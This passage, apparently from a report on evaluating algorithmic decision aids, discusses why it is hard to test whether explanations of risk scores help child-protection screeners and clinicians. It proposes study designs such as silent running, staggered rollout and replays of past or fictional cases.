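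The same design could test explanations with software that did flag students. Reviewers would watch flagged recordings with or without a reason for the flag, such as "looked away from the screen for 12 seconds", and decide whether to accuse the student. Reviewers can easily check that reason against the video, but honest students also look away when they are thinking. If reviewers who saw reasons accused more of the nervous, honest students, the university would have grounds to remove the reasons.

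### Why testing is difficult

Consent is a serious obstacle to testing in these settings. A parent under investigation may fear that refusing to join a study will count against her, and a suicidal patient may be in no state to consider the request. When an agency decides not to investigate a report, the family may never learn that the report was made, and asking the parents for permission to use the case would reveal it. An ethics committee may allow a low-risk study of staff without each family's consent, but the families then have no say in research that could affect them.

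Experts are also scarce. The Colorado county had 19 screeners, and 13 took part in the formal study. Suppose 13 screeners each judge 20 cases, half with explanations and half without, for a total of 130 decisions of each kind. If screeners are right about 70% of the time and their answers are independent, the study has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is about 16 percentage points or more. The average gain from explanations in Haag's meta-analysis was closer to one point.

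Even with enough screeners, researchers often can't tell which decisions were right. At the national rates for 2018, an agency that receives 1,000 reports investigates 560, confirms abuse or neglect in about 94 of those, and never investigates the other 440. If an explanation persuades a team to close a case, the records may look the same whether the child was safe or in danger. Removal from home is also a flawed measure, because a high score may make the agency more likely to remove the child, which would make the prediction come true.

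Other outcomes are clear but rare. Suppose that one in 1,000 patients with a suicide alert dies by suicide within a year. To detect a one-fifth reduction in these deaths, a trial would need about 350,000 patients in each group. Researchers therefore measure a more immediate outcome, such as whether a doctor assessed the patient. A rise in assessments is weaker evidence than it looks, because an assessment is worthwhile only if it leads to help.

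Agencies may also object that a control group would miss out on something useful. This worry is reasonable for a risk score that might save lives but weaker for explanations, because everyone in the trial can have the score while only some staff see the reasons for it. The average benefit of explanations is so small and uncertain that nobody can say in advance which group would be worse off.

### Study designs that reduce the risk

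A system runs silently when it scores live cases but the people deciding them can't see the results. Developers can then check whether its predictions are accurate locally and whether its reasons look sensible, without affecting the cases. Silent running alone can't show how explanations affect decisions, because no decision-maker reads them. An agency could add a second team that sees the score, with or without the reasons, and records what it would have done. The agency would also have to decide beforehand what to do if the silent system flags a child who seems to be in immediate danger. Stepping in would spoil the comparison for that case, but it would be indefensible to leave the child in danger for the sake of the study.

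With a staggered introduction, every team eventually gets the new feature, and chance determines the order. Manz and colleagues used this design for their prompts about cancer patients. To isolate the effect of explanations, an agency could first give every team the score and then add the reasons one team at a time:

| | January–March | April–June | July–September | October–December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
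| Team A | Score | Score and reasons | Score and reasons | Score and reasons |
| Team B | Score | Score | Score and reasons | Score and reasons |
| Team C | Score | Score | Score | Score and reasons |

Between April and September, some teams have the reasons while others don't, so researchers can separate the effect of the reasons from changes that affect all teams, such as a rise in reports when schools reopen after the summer. But with only three teams, one new supervisor could change the result. Several counties would probably have to take part, and teams would have to be kept from seeing the reasons before their turn.

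Replaying past cases is safer and usually quicker. AIhub's *Are model explanations useful in practice?* (2023) describes experiments in which fraud analysts judged old transactions whose outcomes were known. Popular explanation methods did not improve performance on the real tasks that had motivated them. Even these studies took a long time, although a fraudulent payment is much easier to confirm than child neglect.

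For child protection, researchers could use past cases that an agency had investigated thoroughly. Experienced reviewers would agree on the right response to each case without seeing the score. Screeners would then judge the cases with scores, some of them wrong, to test whether explanations help them reject bad scores. Their answers would not affect any child. Screeners would need cases from other counties, since they might remember their own. The study would also leave out reports that nobody investigated, which may well be the ones where a good explanation would matter most.

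Affected people could also take part in a replay, using invented records instead of their own. Researchers could show parents who had been through an investigation the file of a fictional family, with a score, the reasons for it and one planted mistake, such as an arrest that belongs to someone else. They could count how many parents find the mistake with and without the reasons, and how many can explain it well enough for an official to correct it. The results would probably be too optimistic, because a parent reading about a fictional family is calmer than one who might lose her own child.
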